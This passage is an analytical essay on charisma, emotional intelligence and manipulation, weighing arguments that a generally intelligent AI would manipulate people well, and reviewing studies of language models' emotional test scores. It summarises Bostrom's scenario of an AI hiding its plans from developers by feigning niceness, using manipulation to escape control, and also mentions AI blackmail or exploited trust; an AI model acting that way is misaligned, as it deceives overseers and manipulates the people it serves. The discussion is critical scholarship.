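Charisma may depend more on how fast people think than on how well they reason. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic* describes two studies by William von Hippel and colleagues, with 417 participants in total. Participants answered 30 easy questions, such as "Name a precious gem", as fast as they could. In the second study, they also quickly located a dot or identified a pattern. Their friends rated how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were.

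People who thought faster were rated more charismatic, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence and personality. Speed mattered more than IQ, though von Hippel had expected it to matter less. The researchers suggest that quick thinking lets people consider more replies, hide an unsuitable first reaction and make a joke before the moment passes. AI systems also have the advantage of speed in written conversation.

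Some of this link may come from the ratings themselves, because "quick-witted" partly means that someone thinks fast. Speed did not predict other social skills, such as handling conflict or interpreting people's feelings. So a person can apparently be charming without being especially perceptive, which is another reason not to treat social skill as a single ability.

### Emotional skill can serve kindness or harm

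Psychologists began to test the "dark side" of emotional intelligence by asking people how they treat others. *Emotional intelligence, Machiavellianism and emotional manipulation* (Austin, Farrelly and colleagues, 2007) introduced a questionnaire about emotionally manipulative behaviour. High scorers tended to be Machiavellian, meaning they believed in manipulating people and put expediency before principle. But manipulation scores were unrelated to emotional intelligence, and Machiavellian people had lower emotional intelligence on both questionnaires and performance tests. The study left open whether Machiavellian people succeed in manipulating others.

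Later studies also found weak links between emotional intelligence and manipulation. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Manipulation*, which covered 5,687 people, reports a correlation of 0.10 between manipulation and people's own ratings of their emotional abilities. Trait emotional intelligence had a correlation of −0.16 with a tendency to make others feel worse. Each measure of emotional intelligence accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how manipulative people say they are.

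An average close to zero can hide opposite effects in different people. Stéphane Côté and colleagues tested this in two studies, reported in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (2011), by measuring how much people knew about managing emotions. In one study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, people took points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved their chance of winning a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum, there would be no lottery. People who cared more about being moral behaved more generously, especially if they knew a lot about managing emotions.

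In the other study, employees reported how often they had done things like embarrass someone publicly at work. More Machiavellian employees reported more of this behaviour, again especially if they knew a lot about managing emotions. This knowledge seemed to strengthen the inclinations people already had.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this fits with a correlation of zero. Put harm to others, Machiavellianism (M) and emotional knowledge (K) on scales with an average of 0, and suppose:

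harm = 0.2 × M + 0.15 × M × K + a remainder

For people one standard deviation above average in knowledge, each extra unit of Machiavellianism adds 0.35 to harm, compared with 0.05 for people one standard deviation below average. Yet if Machiavellianism and knowledge are unrelated and follow bell curves, knowledge has no overall correlation with harm, because it raises harm in Machiavellian people and lowers it in others. So the near-zero correlations don't show that emotional skill is harmless when the person who has it wants to exploit people.

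Côté's studies don't show that emotional skill makes manipulation succeed, either. Someone can humiliate a colleague without changing what the colleague believes or does. The employees also described their own behaviour, so those who knew more about emotions may simply have been better at noticing when they had hurt someone.

### Do manipulative people lack the skill or the motive?

Psychologists often study Machiavellianism together with narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (callousness and a lack of remorse). They call the three the dark triad. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, combined 38 studies and found these correlations with emotional intelligence:

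| | All measures | Ability tests | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Psychopathy | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The result for psychopathy depends heavily on the questionnaire, ranging from −0.43 with a very short one to 0.05 with a longer one. Miao and colleagues also found signs of severe publication bias in the narcissism studies, so the narcissism figure is the least reliable. Still, *The Complicated Relationship Between the Dark Triad and Emotional Intelligence* (Walker, Double and Birney, 2021) reviewed 48 studies and found an overall negative link in all but one.

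One explanation is that manipulative people lack emotional skill. Christophe Haag, who studied managers, argues in Management-Issues' *Study links low emotional intelligence to manipulative management styles* that some manipulate because they don't know how to lead honestly. On this view, people resort to clumsy guilt trips when they can't win others over.

The other explanation is that people with dark traits can understand others' feelings but don't care to. Kajonius and Björkman (2020), in *Individuals with dark traits have the ability but not the disposition*, measured both the ability and the inclination to empathise in 278 people. Dark traits were unrelated to scores on a performance test of empathy, but strongly related to a lower inclination to empathise (−0.47). Cognitive ability predicted scores on the test (0.31).

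That result is hard to reconcile with the correlation of −0.31 between Machiavellianism and ability tests, unless those tests partly measure motive. They may do so, because the best way to manage an emotion depends on what a person wants. Someone who would rather win than make peace may score lower even if they know how to calm people down. Motive probably explains a good part of the negative correlation, but a lack of skill may explain some of it too.

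Neither explanation rules out skilled manipulators. If Machiavellianism and emotional intelligence correlate at −0.3, about one in four people two standard deviations above average in Machiavellianism would still have above-average emotional intelligence. Rico-Bordera, Piqueras and colleagues (2025), in *The connection between dark traits and emotional intelligence*, looked for such a group among 1,241 Spanish students and 392 other adults. According to Simply Psychology's *Dark Side of Emotional Intelligence*, they found no cluster of people high in both. But most of their measures of emotional intelligence were self-ratings, and the one performance test was unreliable. The method sorts people into a few common types, so it could easily miss a rare one.

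### Trust, status and relationships

Intelligence and emotional skill leave most of the differences in human influence unexplained. Squaring the leadership correlations of 0.21 and 0.27 shows that they account for only 4 to 7% of the differences in leadership. In the study by Antonakis and colleagues, intelligence explained about 4% of the differences in managers' ratings beyond what age, sex and personality explained, even with the curve included. All these traits together explained 22%.

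Adding the company, the country and the year raised that to 55%. Some of the increase is probably chance, because the model had about 30 extra variables for only 171 managers, and even irrelevant variables would have added about 15 percentage points. The rest of the increase suggests that how good a leader looks depends a good deal on where they work and whom they lead.

People who rated the same manager also disagreed widely. Only about 16% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between managers. The rest came from measurement error and from differences among raters, including their relationships with the manager.

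Small correlations can still matter to someone who tries to influence thousands of people, because a slight advantage adds up. The studies compared people, nearly all of whom have enough intelligence and emotional skill to hold a conversation, so they can't show how influential someone would be with no understanding of others, or with far more than any human has.

Some advantages in influencing others have little to do with cleverness or emotional skill. Physical attractiveness affects who becomes a leader, according to *The Beauty Bias and Leader Emergence* (2025). Status matters too. Schlegel and colleagues note that sometimes only the more powerful negotiator's personal characteristics affect a negotiation. A manager who controls people's pay can get them to work late without persuading them of anything.

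Trust is harder to measure in these studies because it depends on both people and usually takes time. A patient may accept an operation on the advice of a family doctor they have known for 20 years and refuse the same advice from a cleverer stranger. Con artists often spend weeks earning trust before they ask for money. Emotional skill may well help people build such trust, as the Swiss negotiations suggest, since the better emotion readers were more likable. But nearly all of those pairs were strangers who negotiated once, for half an hour at most, so the study could not show how much being likable would have increased their influence over several years.

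## 2007 to 2025: The argument that a generally intelligent AI would manipulate people well

Intelligent people are only slightly better than others at leading, and hardly better at selling. So when someone warns that a very intelligent AI could manipulate us, an obvious reply is that intelligence isn't what makes people influential. Writers who worry about AI have heard this reply for years, and answer that it relies on too narrow an idea of intelligence.

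### Charisma and the kidneys

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that people hear the word "intelligence" and think of book learning. They imagine a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, or a professor who couldn't cope outside a university, and then say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain".

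Yudkowsky took the ordinary human being as his model of intelligence. Our ancestors had no claws, armour or venom, and nothing about them suggested that their descendants would build nuclear weapons or walk on the Moon. Humans also started without money and invented it, so Yudkowsky thought it odd to ask where an AI would get any. In his view, an AI with the same ability to work out how to reach distant goals should be able to do a great deal over the internet without a robot body.

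Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the argument in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that nerds don't run the world and that many of the most successful people are charismatic politicians, executives or pop stars. But they use "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice rather than nerds from jocks, which includes the ability to design a spacecraft, aim a rifle and move a crowd to tears.

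On this definition, most of the evidence about influential people is irrelevant because it only compares humans with one another. A correlation of 0.04 between cleverness and sales among salespeople can't be used to predict how a much larger difference in intelligence, such as that between a mouse and a human, would affect sales.

### Social manipulation as a superpower

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. They are improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards doing what it wants.

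Bostrom counts an AI's skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that was better at manipulating people than the best living con artist would not qualify if the world's advertisers, diplomats and preachers could together outdo it.

He also doesn't assume that an AI would have social skill from the start. AI systems might have very uneven abilities, but one that was good at AI research could build the skills it lacked. A blog summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes him listing "empathy" and "political acumen" among the things such a system could develop. In his scenario, the AI first improves itself, then makes a long-term plan and hides it from its developers by pretending to be nice. Social skill would matter most while it was hiding the plan, and it would act openly only once nobody could stop it.

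This version of the argument assumes only that a good enough researcher could build a system that understands people, not that general intelligence includes understanding them. Building one seems plausible, since engineers don't have to be charming to train a charming chatbot. But some skills are easier to improve than others. An AI that rewrites a program can run it and see immediately whether it works, but to become more charming it would need people to respond to it, or very good simulations of people. Edward Thorndike had the same worry in 1920 about testing social intelligence in a laboratory. A system that already talks with many users would have plenty of responses to learn from, but one that worked in isolation would have to rely on what it already knew about people.

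### Does "general intelligence" change its meaning?

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski criticised Bostrom's book in a 2016 talk, also called *Superintelligence*. One of his complaints was that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, the ability to model human behaviour, or skill with language, depending on the context. An argument that switches between these meanings does not establish its conclusion.

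Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a meaning of "general intelligence" that includes every mental power that separates humans from mice. Charisma is one of those powers, so an AI with general intelligence in this sense has charisma. This argument is valid but not very informative, because nobody could know that an AI had general intelligence in this sense without first checking whether it had charisma. An AI's other abilities don't show that it has charisma, just as a sprinter's speed doesn't show that he can throw a javelin, even though decathletes throw it by definition.

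The argument is more informative if "general intelligence" means something we could recognise without looking at social skill, such as outstanding ability in reasoning, programming and science. But then we need a reason to expect social skill to come with it, and the remark about kidneys isn't one, because much of what the brain does has little to do with g. Balance depends on the brain, but we don't expect great mathematicians to have unusually good balance. EVR, the accountant with the frontal injury, still had a superior IQ after his ability to run his life collapsed, even though both depended on the brain.

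MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* denies that Bostrom switches between meanings, and argues that the case for worrying about AI stays much the same without the phrase "general intelligence". People with more working memory or quicker minds do better at almost every demanding mental task. Humans can also build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines. Evolution can't have given us a separate brain module for each, so some of our abilities must be very general.

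The point about memory and speed concerns differences among people, which is the kind of evidence that supports g, while the point about submarines concerns the difference between humans and other species. Both are reasonable, but neither shows that technical skill comes with social skill. MIRI adds that solving mental problems helps in conflicts between people, but its example is designing and aiming a rifle, which is very different from winning someone's trust.

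Read more charitably, Yudkowsky and Soares may be describing the kind of machine they worry about rather than inferring charisma from other abilities. Their claim would then be that if someone builds a machine with what they call "the whole package", it will be able to sway crowds. That leaves the forecast that someone will build one, for which there is a decent case. MIRI notes the obvious profit in systems that can solve a wider variety of practical problems, and dealing with customers, patients or colleagues is a large part of many jobs. Companies therefore have a reason to give AI social skill whether or not it would appear by itself.

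### How much do people count in the definitions?

Legg and Hutter's informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, seems to leave plenty of room for social skill. But in *Universal Intelligence* they also turn the definition into a formula, and the formula gives a different impression:

intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many of them. They give simpler ones more weight so that an agent scores higher if it prefers simple explanations, as people do when they continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10.

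This weighting gives tasks that involve people very little influence on the score. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin game takes 20 bits to describe and that negotiating with a realistic person takes 1,020. The coin game then counts 2^1000 times as much, a number with 302 digits. An agent would raise its score more by getting very slightly better at guessing coins than by winning every negotiation.

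Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result for chess. They calculate that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would have very low universal intelligence, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out more generally that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, though nearly all environments are more complex. A description of a person is certainly longer than the rules of chess, which fit on a page.

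In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) put the chance of meeting other agents under such a weighting at "almost 0" in most cases. They compare using it to defining intelligence for life on Mars. They propose starting instead with simple environments that contain several agents. At each step, agents that earn little reward are more likely to die, and new ones replace them. The environment also changes from time to time, so no agent can survive just by getting used to one set of rules. After many steps, most of the remaining agents are good at dealing with one another, and a newcomer has to deal with them to do well. The longer the process runs and the more agents it includes, the more social the definition of intelligence becomes.

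Nobody could calculate this exactly, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest a practical approximation in which agents that pass one level of a test become part of the next level. Their definition still has many settings that someone has to choose.

Legg and Hutter's formula also depends on a choice, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs the program. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that a suitable machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment. If "a room full of people" were a very short program on the chosen machine, the formula would measure little besides social skill. The formula therefore can't settle whether general intelligence includes understanding people, since the answer is "barely" with a natural choice of machine but could be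 "almost entirely" with a contrived one.

Legg and Hutter do, however, describe a perfect agent called AIXI, which has the highest possible score. They cite a proof that it eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent could do so. No computer can run AIXI, and even if one could, environments with people might not allow the trial and error it needs to learn. Someone who catches the agent in a lie may never trust it again, even if it learns from the mistake.

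The ten-domain definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues requires some understanding of people, but gives it little weight. They place cognitive empathy under common sense, which is worth 2 points out of 100. Theory of mind is worth another 2. Recognising emotions in faces is part of visual perception, which is worth 4 in total. A system could score zero in all three categories and still get 92%.

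One of their sample questions is similar to the story of Sally and her marble. Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know that. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, earned both theory-of-mind points but scored nothing for storing long-term memories. This is a strange profile for a manipulator, who would understand a victim's beliefs but not remember the victim the next day.

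The psychologists' debate about where emotional intelligence belongs could change these scores. MacCann and colleagues proposed it as a broad ability alongside fluid reasoning. If Hendrycks and colleagues had added it as an eleventh domain with the same weight as the others, it would be worth about 9 points. They acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable and recommend reporting a system's whole profile instead of just the total.

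*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. This matters a lot for manipulation, because identifying a lonely person when an examiner asks is easier than noticing the loneliness unprompted during a conversation about train times.

### Toddlers and chimpanzees

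In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tasks to children aged two and a half and to two of our closest relatives, chimpanzees and orangutans. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, a later study of birds, reports that the children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical tasks, such as those involving space, quantities and causes, but that the children did much better than both kinds of ape on social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues argued that these results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

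The result could support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If the human advantage appears first and most clearly in dealing with others, then social skill would be central to what separates us from other animals, and a machine with the same abilities should be very good with people.

But the result counts against the idea that social skill follows from technical skill. The chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks and did worse on the social ones. An AI might likewise be excellent with objects, programs and proofs without being good with people.

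We can't learn everything about adults from a study of toddlers. Adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical tasks as well as social ones, and much of this advantage comes from what people learn from one another. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant asks why Bostrom credits general intelligence with human success when the cause might be our ability to store knowledge and pass it on. If that is right, an AI could gain a similar advantage without social skill or any understanding of humans, since, as MIRI observes, one copy of an AI that learns a skill can quickly pass it on to all the others.

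The children's lead may also come partly from their early experience. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a hypothesis that in the first year of life, human babies spend months watching their caregivers because they are alert long before they can move around, while young chimpanzees can explore by themselves. These habits of attention would then make humans learn socially and apes learn more individually for the rest of their lives. If the hypothesis is correct, social skill depends heavily on what a learner pays attention to early on. By analogy, we might expect more social skill from a system trained on human conversation than from an equally capable one trained on physics simulations.

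### Why the human correlation doesn't carry over

Emotional intelligence loads about 0.7 on g in people, but this loading can't be used to forecast the emotional intelligence of machines. A person with an IQ of 130 has an expected emotional intelligence of 121. Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455, for which the same equation gives a meaningless score of about 4,550. According to the blog summary, Bostrom warns that such an AI might consist of special-purpose programs that are superhumanly good at intelligence tests and not much else.

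*Universal Intelligence* explains why IQ tests work for humans but might not for machines. Anyone who gives a person an IQ test assumes that the person is not just a collection of tricks for answering IQ questions. That is a safe assumption about humans, so people don't state it, but a programmer could easily build a machine that violates it, with one program for number series, another for shapes and a third for verbal analogies.

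The part of emotional intelligence that g doesn't predict varies within limits among people, because they all have human brains and nearly all grew up among other humans. We have no reason to expect the same limits for machines. A machine's emotional skill could be far higher or lower than we would predict from its reasoning, and the equation for people wouldn't help us guess which.

Whichever theory of g is right, the correlation in people comes from how human minds work or develop. Language models might show a similar correlation, since learning what words mean probably helps them both reason and understand feelings. But we would have to test that in the models.

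Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take this line of thought furthest in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to be a "strange" intelligence that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns we don't see in people. It may show superhuman insight and make bizarre mistakes within the same subject. They argue that no single scale can rank every mind's general intelligence without arbitrary choices. They note that, at best, IQ scores correlate with some wider capacity only in humans. An AI's good scores on one type of task are therefore no evidence that it has human-like abilities elsewhere.

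Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same rule to failures. We would conclude that a person who missed an obvious joke was bad at reading people, but a chatbot that missed it may still be very good at changing minds. They discuss image-recognition programs that mislabel pictures after changes too small for humans to see. Experiments suggest that these programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't detect. An AI might similarly influence people by picking up patterns, unnoticed by any human persuader, in how they respond to wording. This could work even if we didn't recognise it as understanding people.

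AI could still turn out to be good with people, but its success in mathematics or programming doesn't show that it will be. Among AI models, as among people, scores on many tests rise together, and social skill could turn out to rise with them. We would have shown this only for a particular family of machines, though, and it might not hold if developers built them differently.

### Hawking's cat

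Cegłowski also doubted that much greater intelligence gives much control over others. His example was Stephen Hawking, then one of the most brilliant people alive, who could not have talked his cat into a cat carrier. Even if Hawking had modelled the cat's behaviour and devoted his career to feline motivation, the cat could still have refused. Hawking's disability matters to the comparison because an AI on a server, having no body, would also have to get its way by talking. Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly, could have used force, but his intelligence would have had little to do with the result.

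More seriously, Cegłowski sees no guarantee that an AI far more intelligent than us could "think like a human", any more than we can think like a cat.

MIRI replies that people are much easier to persuade than cats. We are social and often act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone can persuade, hire or blackmail us with text alone. MIRI adds that even a cat will learn to enter a carrier if you have time to reward it step by step, and that an AI could hire someone online to put the cat in the carrier.

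The reply is convincing about the cat example, which fails because cats have no language, and language is what an AI would use to influence us. But most of MIRI's alternatives, such as hiring people with money or blackmailing them with a secret, don't require any understanding of feelings. The reply therefore supports the claim that an AI could get people to do things more than the claim that it would do so through emotional insight.

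It also doesn't fully answer the doubt about thinking like a human. A better answer is that AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want, fear and regret. We have no comparable record from cats, and would probably be much better at predicting them if we did. It is less clear how much this helps with a particular person whose writing the AI hasn't read.

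### Trust and authority

Influence also depends on who is speaking. Cegłowski describes visitors in funny robes who come to your door and explain that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, you can't find a flaw in their case. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all your experience suggests that they are a cult. Cegłowski directs the example at people who warn about AI, but it applies equally to an AI with a brilliant argument, because people can ignore an argument they can't refute.

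A newly built AI doesn't control people's pay, as a manager does, and hasn't built up years of trust, as a family doctor has. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a broader version of this objection in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Davis denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligent computer's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice, but mostly don't affect how mice live.

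But an AI can acquire trust and authority. It might talk with the same person every day for years, or act through a company that people already trust. It might also earn trust by being useful. Drivers follow a navigation app because its directions are usually right, even though it has no information about how they feel. If an AI gives good advice about taxes, medicine and software for long enough, many people will probably believe it about other things too. A generally competent AI could gain influence this way without any emotional intelligence, and people would be open to manipulation if the system or its owner later exploited their trust.

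The objection shows a gap in the last step of the four-step argument, because an AI could understand people perfectly and still have no one who listens to it. Bostrom's list of superpowers partly allows for this, since it treats making money and strategic planning as separate skills from social manipulation. The objection doesn't show, however, that AI will lack influence.

### Two routes to a persuasive machine

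Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, expects AI to become emotionally smarter than people, and therefore better at manipulating their emotions. His reasoning is close to the four-step argument because it also derives the power to manipulate people from a better understanding of their feelings.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would instead become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. If he is right, superhuman persuasion can't be a by-product of superhuman general intelligence. Persuasion would be more like chess, which machines mastered while they were still very bad at most other things.

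An AI could become persuasive early, without much emotional understanding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program writes 100 versions of a fundraising message. On average, 2% of readers donate, and the versions' true donation rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The program sends each version to enough people to find out which works best. The best of 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so about 2.5% of its readers will donate. The charity gets about a quarter more donations than it would from an average message, even if the program has no explanation for the difference. The best message might appeal to guilt or pride, or might just have a clearer first sentence.

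Altman's prediction could therefore be right even if emotional intelligence had a loading of zero on g. A persuasive machine could rely on testing, speed, patience or a huge stock of facts. It could also have real emotional skill that it learned directly from examples, without being very good at physics. The studies that place emotional intelligence among human mental abilities aren't evidence for or against any of these possibilities.

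Hinton's prediction doesn't strictly require g and emotional skill to be correlated in people either, since a model might learn about feelings from text regardless. It does require that understanding feelings helps a model change minds. If AI models that understand emotion better turned out to be no more persuasive than others, Hinton's reasoning would look doubtful, but Altman's would be unaffected.

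## 2023 to 2026: Do more capable language models understand emotion better?

Emotional intelligence loads about 0.7 on g in people, but that number doesn't apply to machines. Researchers can run the same kind of study on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the models that do better at mathematics and general knowledge also do better at reading feelings, more capable AI should usually understand people better.

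Studies of hundreds or thousands of models have found a strong general factor, but they didn't include emotional tests. Most studies that did include them covered only a handful of models.

### A general factor in 591 models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac started with public scores for 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many were near copies of one another, so the researchers kept the 591 that seemed distinct enough. Each had taken 12 tests on arithmetic, common sense, reading comprehension, law, health and other subjects.

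The correlations among the tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. A set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics had the highest loading on this factor, at 0.96.

This factor is strong partly because of how the models were tested. A model doesn't get tired, so it can answer thousands of questions, and long tests have less of the measurement error that weakens correlations. But when Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63. A bigger problem is that three sets of knowledge questions correlated 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were practically the same test.

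None of the 12 tests measured emotional skill, so the results show that a model good at algebra is usually good at history too, but not whether it is good with feelings. Ilić and Gignac also left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much the models have already learned.

### How much of the factor is size?

Unlike people, language models range in size from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bigger models tend to do better at everything, which could make all the tests correlate even if they had nothing else in common. Among the 591 models, the number of parameters correlated 0.54 with the general factor, with most of the gain coming below about ten billion parameters.

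Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which language models once did worse than the average person. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and model size predicted 47% of the variation in that factor.

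Kearns's other results support a weaker conclusion. After Kearns subtracted the scores that size alone would predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So size explains part of the correlation, but models of the same size still differ in how well they perform across tasks.

Kearns also tried an analysis in which size influences several separate abilities. The dominant factor then broke up into three main ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. A version that ignored size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split isn't good evidence that size had created the dominant factor. Both versions adjusted for the S-shaped curve along which scores usually rise, from guessing towards 100%, and that adjustment, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

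The nearest thing to an emotional test among the 19 tasks was one on detecting sarcasm.

For a forecast, it may not matter much whether size is the cause. If bigger models are better at both mathematics and emotions, the next big model will probably be better at both too. The cause matters more if developers improve their models in other ways. A company that improves a model's mathematical skill by training it on more mathematics can't count on the model's emotional skill improving too.

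### Did reasoning models break up the general factor?

Krakauer compared several generations of models on four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component, which is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation, works much like a general factor. It explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80% among seven from the following months. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, then appeared. Among four models released from September 2024 on, the first component explained only 64%.

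Four models are far too few to show that general ability in AI has begun to split into separate abilities. Even random scores for four models on four tests would typically produce a first component explaining around 60% of the variance, so 64% is almost no evidence either way. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor.

In a more informative check on 19 models and five tests, Krakauer removed the steady improvement with release date from each test's scores. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive, so the general factor is more than a by-product of progress over time. But these tests didn't measure emotional skill either.

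### A correlation of 0.97

*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) is the most direct attempt to compare emotional and general ability across models. It has 60 questions about tense conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the dialogues, and Paech chose the questions and decided the right answers. In one dialogue, Cecilia tells an art critic named Brandon that his words can shatter lives, and he replies that art isn't for the faint-hearted. The model must rate how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon feels at the end, each from 0 to 10.

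Suppose a model answers 6, 0, 7 and 7. The scoring first shrinks the ratings so that they add up to 10, which gives 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. Paech's own answers are 1, 0, 4 and 5. The score is 10 minus the total difference:

10 − (2 + 0 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 6

Models' scores on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, correlated 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Taken at face value, this means emotional understanding and general knowledge are almost the same thing in language models. In people, understanding emotions correlates only about 0.43 with reasoning and knowledge.

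The true relationship is probably weaker. The models in Paech's table range from Ada, an early OpenAI model that scored 2, to GPT-4, which scored 63. Such a wide range of ability inflates correlations. If a study included both toddlers and professors, nearly all the tests in it would correlate with one another. A narrow range has the opposite effect.

Paech also saw agreement with general benchmarks as a sign of a good test, and defended the answer key partly by how it ranked the models. A key that ranked them very differently might have seemed wrong. The high correlation is therefore partly a standard the test had to meet, so it isn't an independent finding.

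The same table has a cleaner comparison, because Meta trained the three sizes of its Llama 2 chat model in much the same way. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 25, the one with 13 billion scored 33, and the one with 70 billion scored 52. An outside developer had tuned another copy of the largest Llama 2 for role-play, and it scored 55. So size made a large difference to how well these models understood emotion, and tuning for role-play may have added a little.

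All these models are from 2023 or earlier, and EQ-Bench has since changed. Its third version, from 2025, tests what models do in longer role-played conversations, such as a relationship conflict or a dispute at work, so the 0.97 correlation may not hold for it.

### Better than people on five tests

Early comparisons with people gave mixed results. *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) scored models on a human scale and found that most were near the average. Anthropic's Claude scored 106, and OpenAI's older DaVinci scored 87, which was higher than 18% of people. Paech objected that this test placed even Curie, a small early model, above the average person. The test used the average of people's answers as the correct answer, much like the MSCEIT's consensus scoring, so a model couldn't earn a higher score by understanding emotions better than those people did.

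In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97 on a test of emotional awareness. The averages for French men and women are 56 and 59. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced 400 new questions that require careful reasoning about feelings. But *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the EmoBench result as a substantial gap between models and humans.

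The best-known result in the models' favour comes from Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro's *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025). They gave five tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. On average, the models scored 81% and people scored 56%.

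| Test | What it covers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Likely feelings in a situation | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Mixed feelings | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Best response to a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva test, managing others | Handling upset colleagues and clients | 75% | 45% |
| Geneva test, regulating oneself | Coping with one's own feelings | 86% | 56% |

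Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, reached a similar conclusion about social situations.

Language models' lead over people in regulating one's own feelings is large but means the least. People lose points on that test for admitting that they would brood. A language model has no troubles of its own to brood over, so it only has to recognise which thoughts are healthy.

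The human figures come from the people, mostly students, who took part in the tests' original trials. They are a reasonable comparison, but not a demanding one. The tests used only text, so they did not measure the ability to read faces and voices.

Comparing OpenAI's two models gives a small hint about whether better reasoning helps, since ChatGPT-o1 is a reasoning model and ChatGPT-4 is not. On the first test in the table, which covers understanding emotions, o1 scored 85% and ChatGPT-4 scored 72%. On the two tests of managing emotions, o1 was 8 points ahead on one and 8 points behind on the other. In people, too, understanding emotions is more closely related to g than managing them is. Two models are too few to establish the same pattern in machines, but it would be worth testing with several hundred.

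### Had the models seen the answers?

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, that may include the tests. Anyone can download the full question lists for the first three tests in the table. A model trained on them, and on discussions of the answers, might be recalling the answers instead of reasoning.

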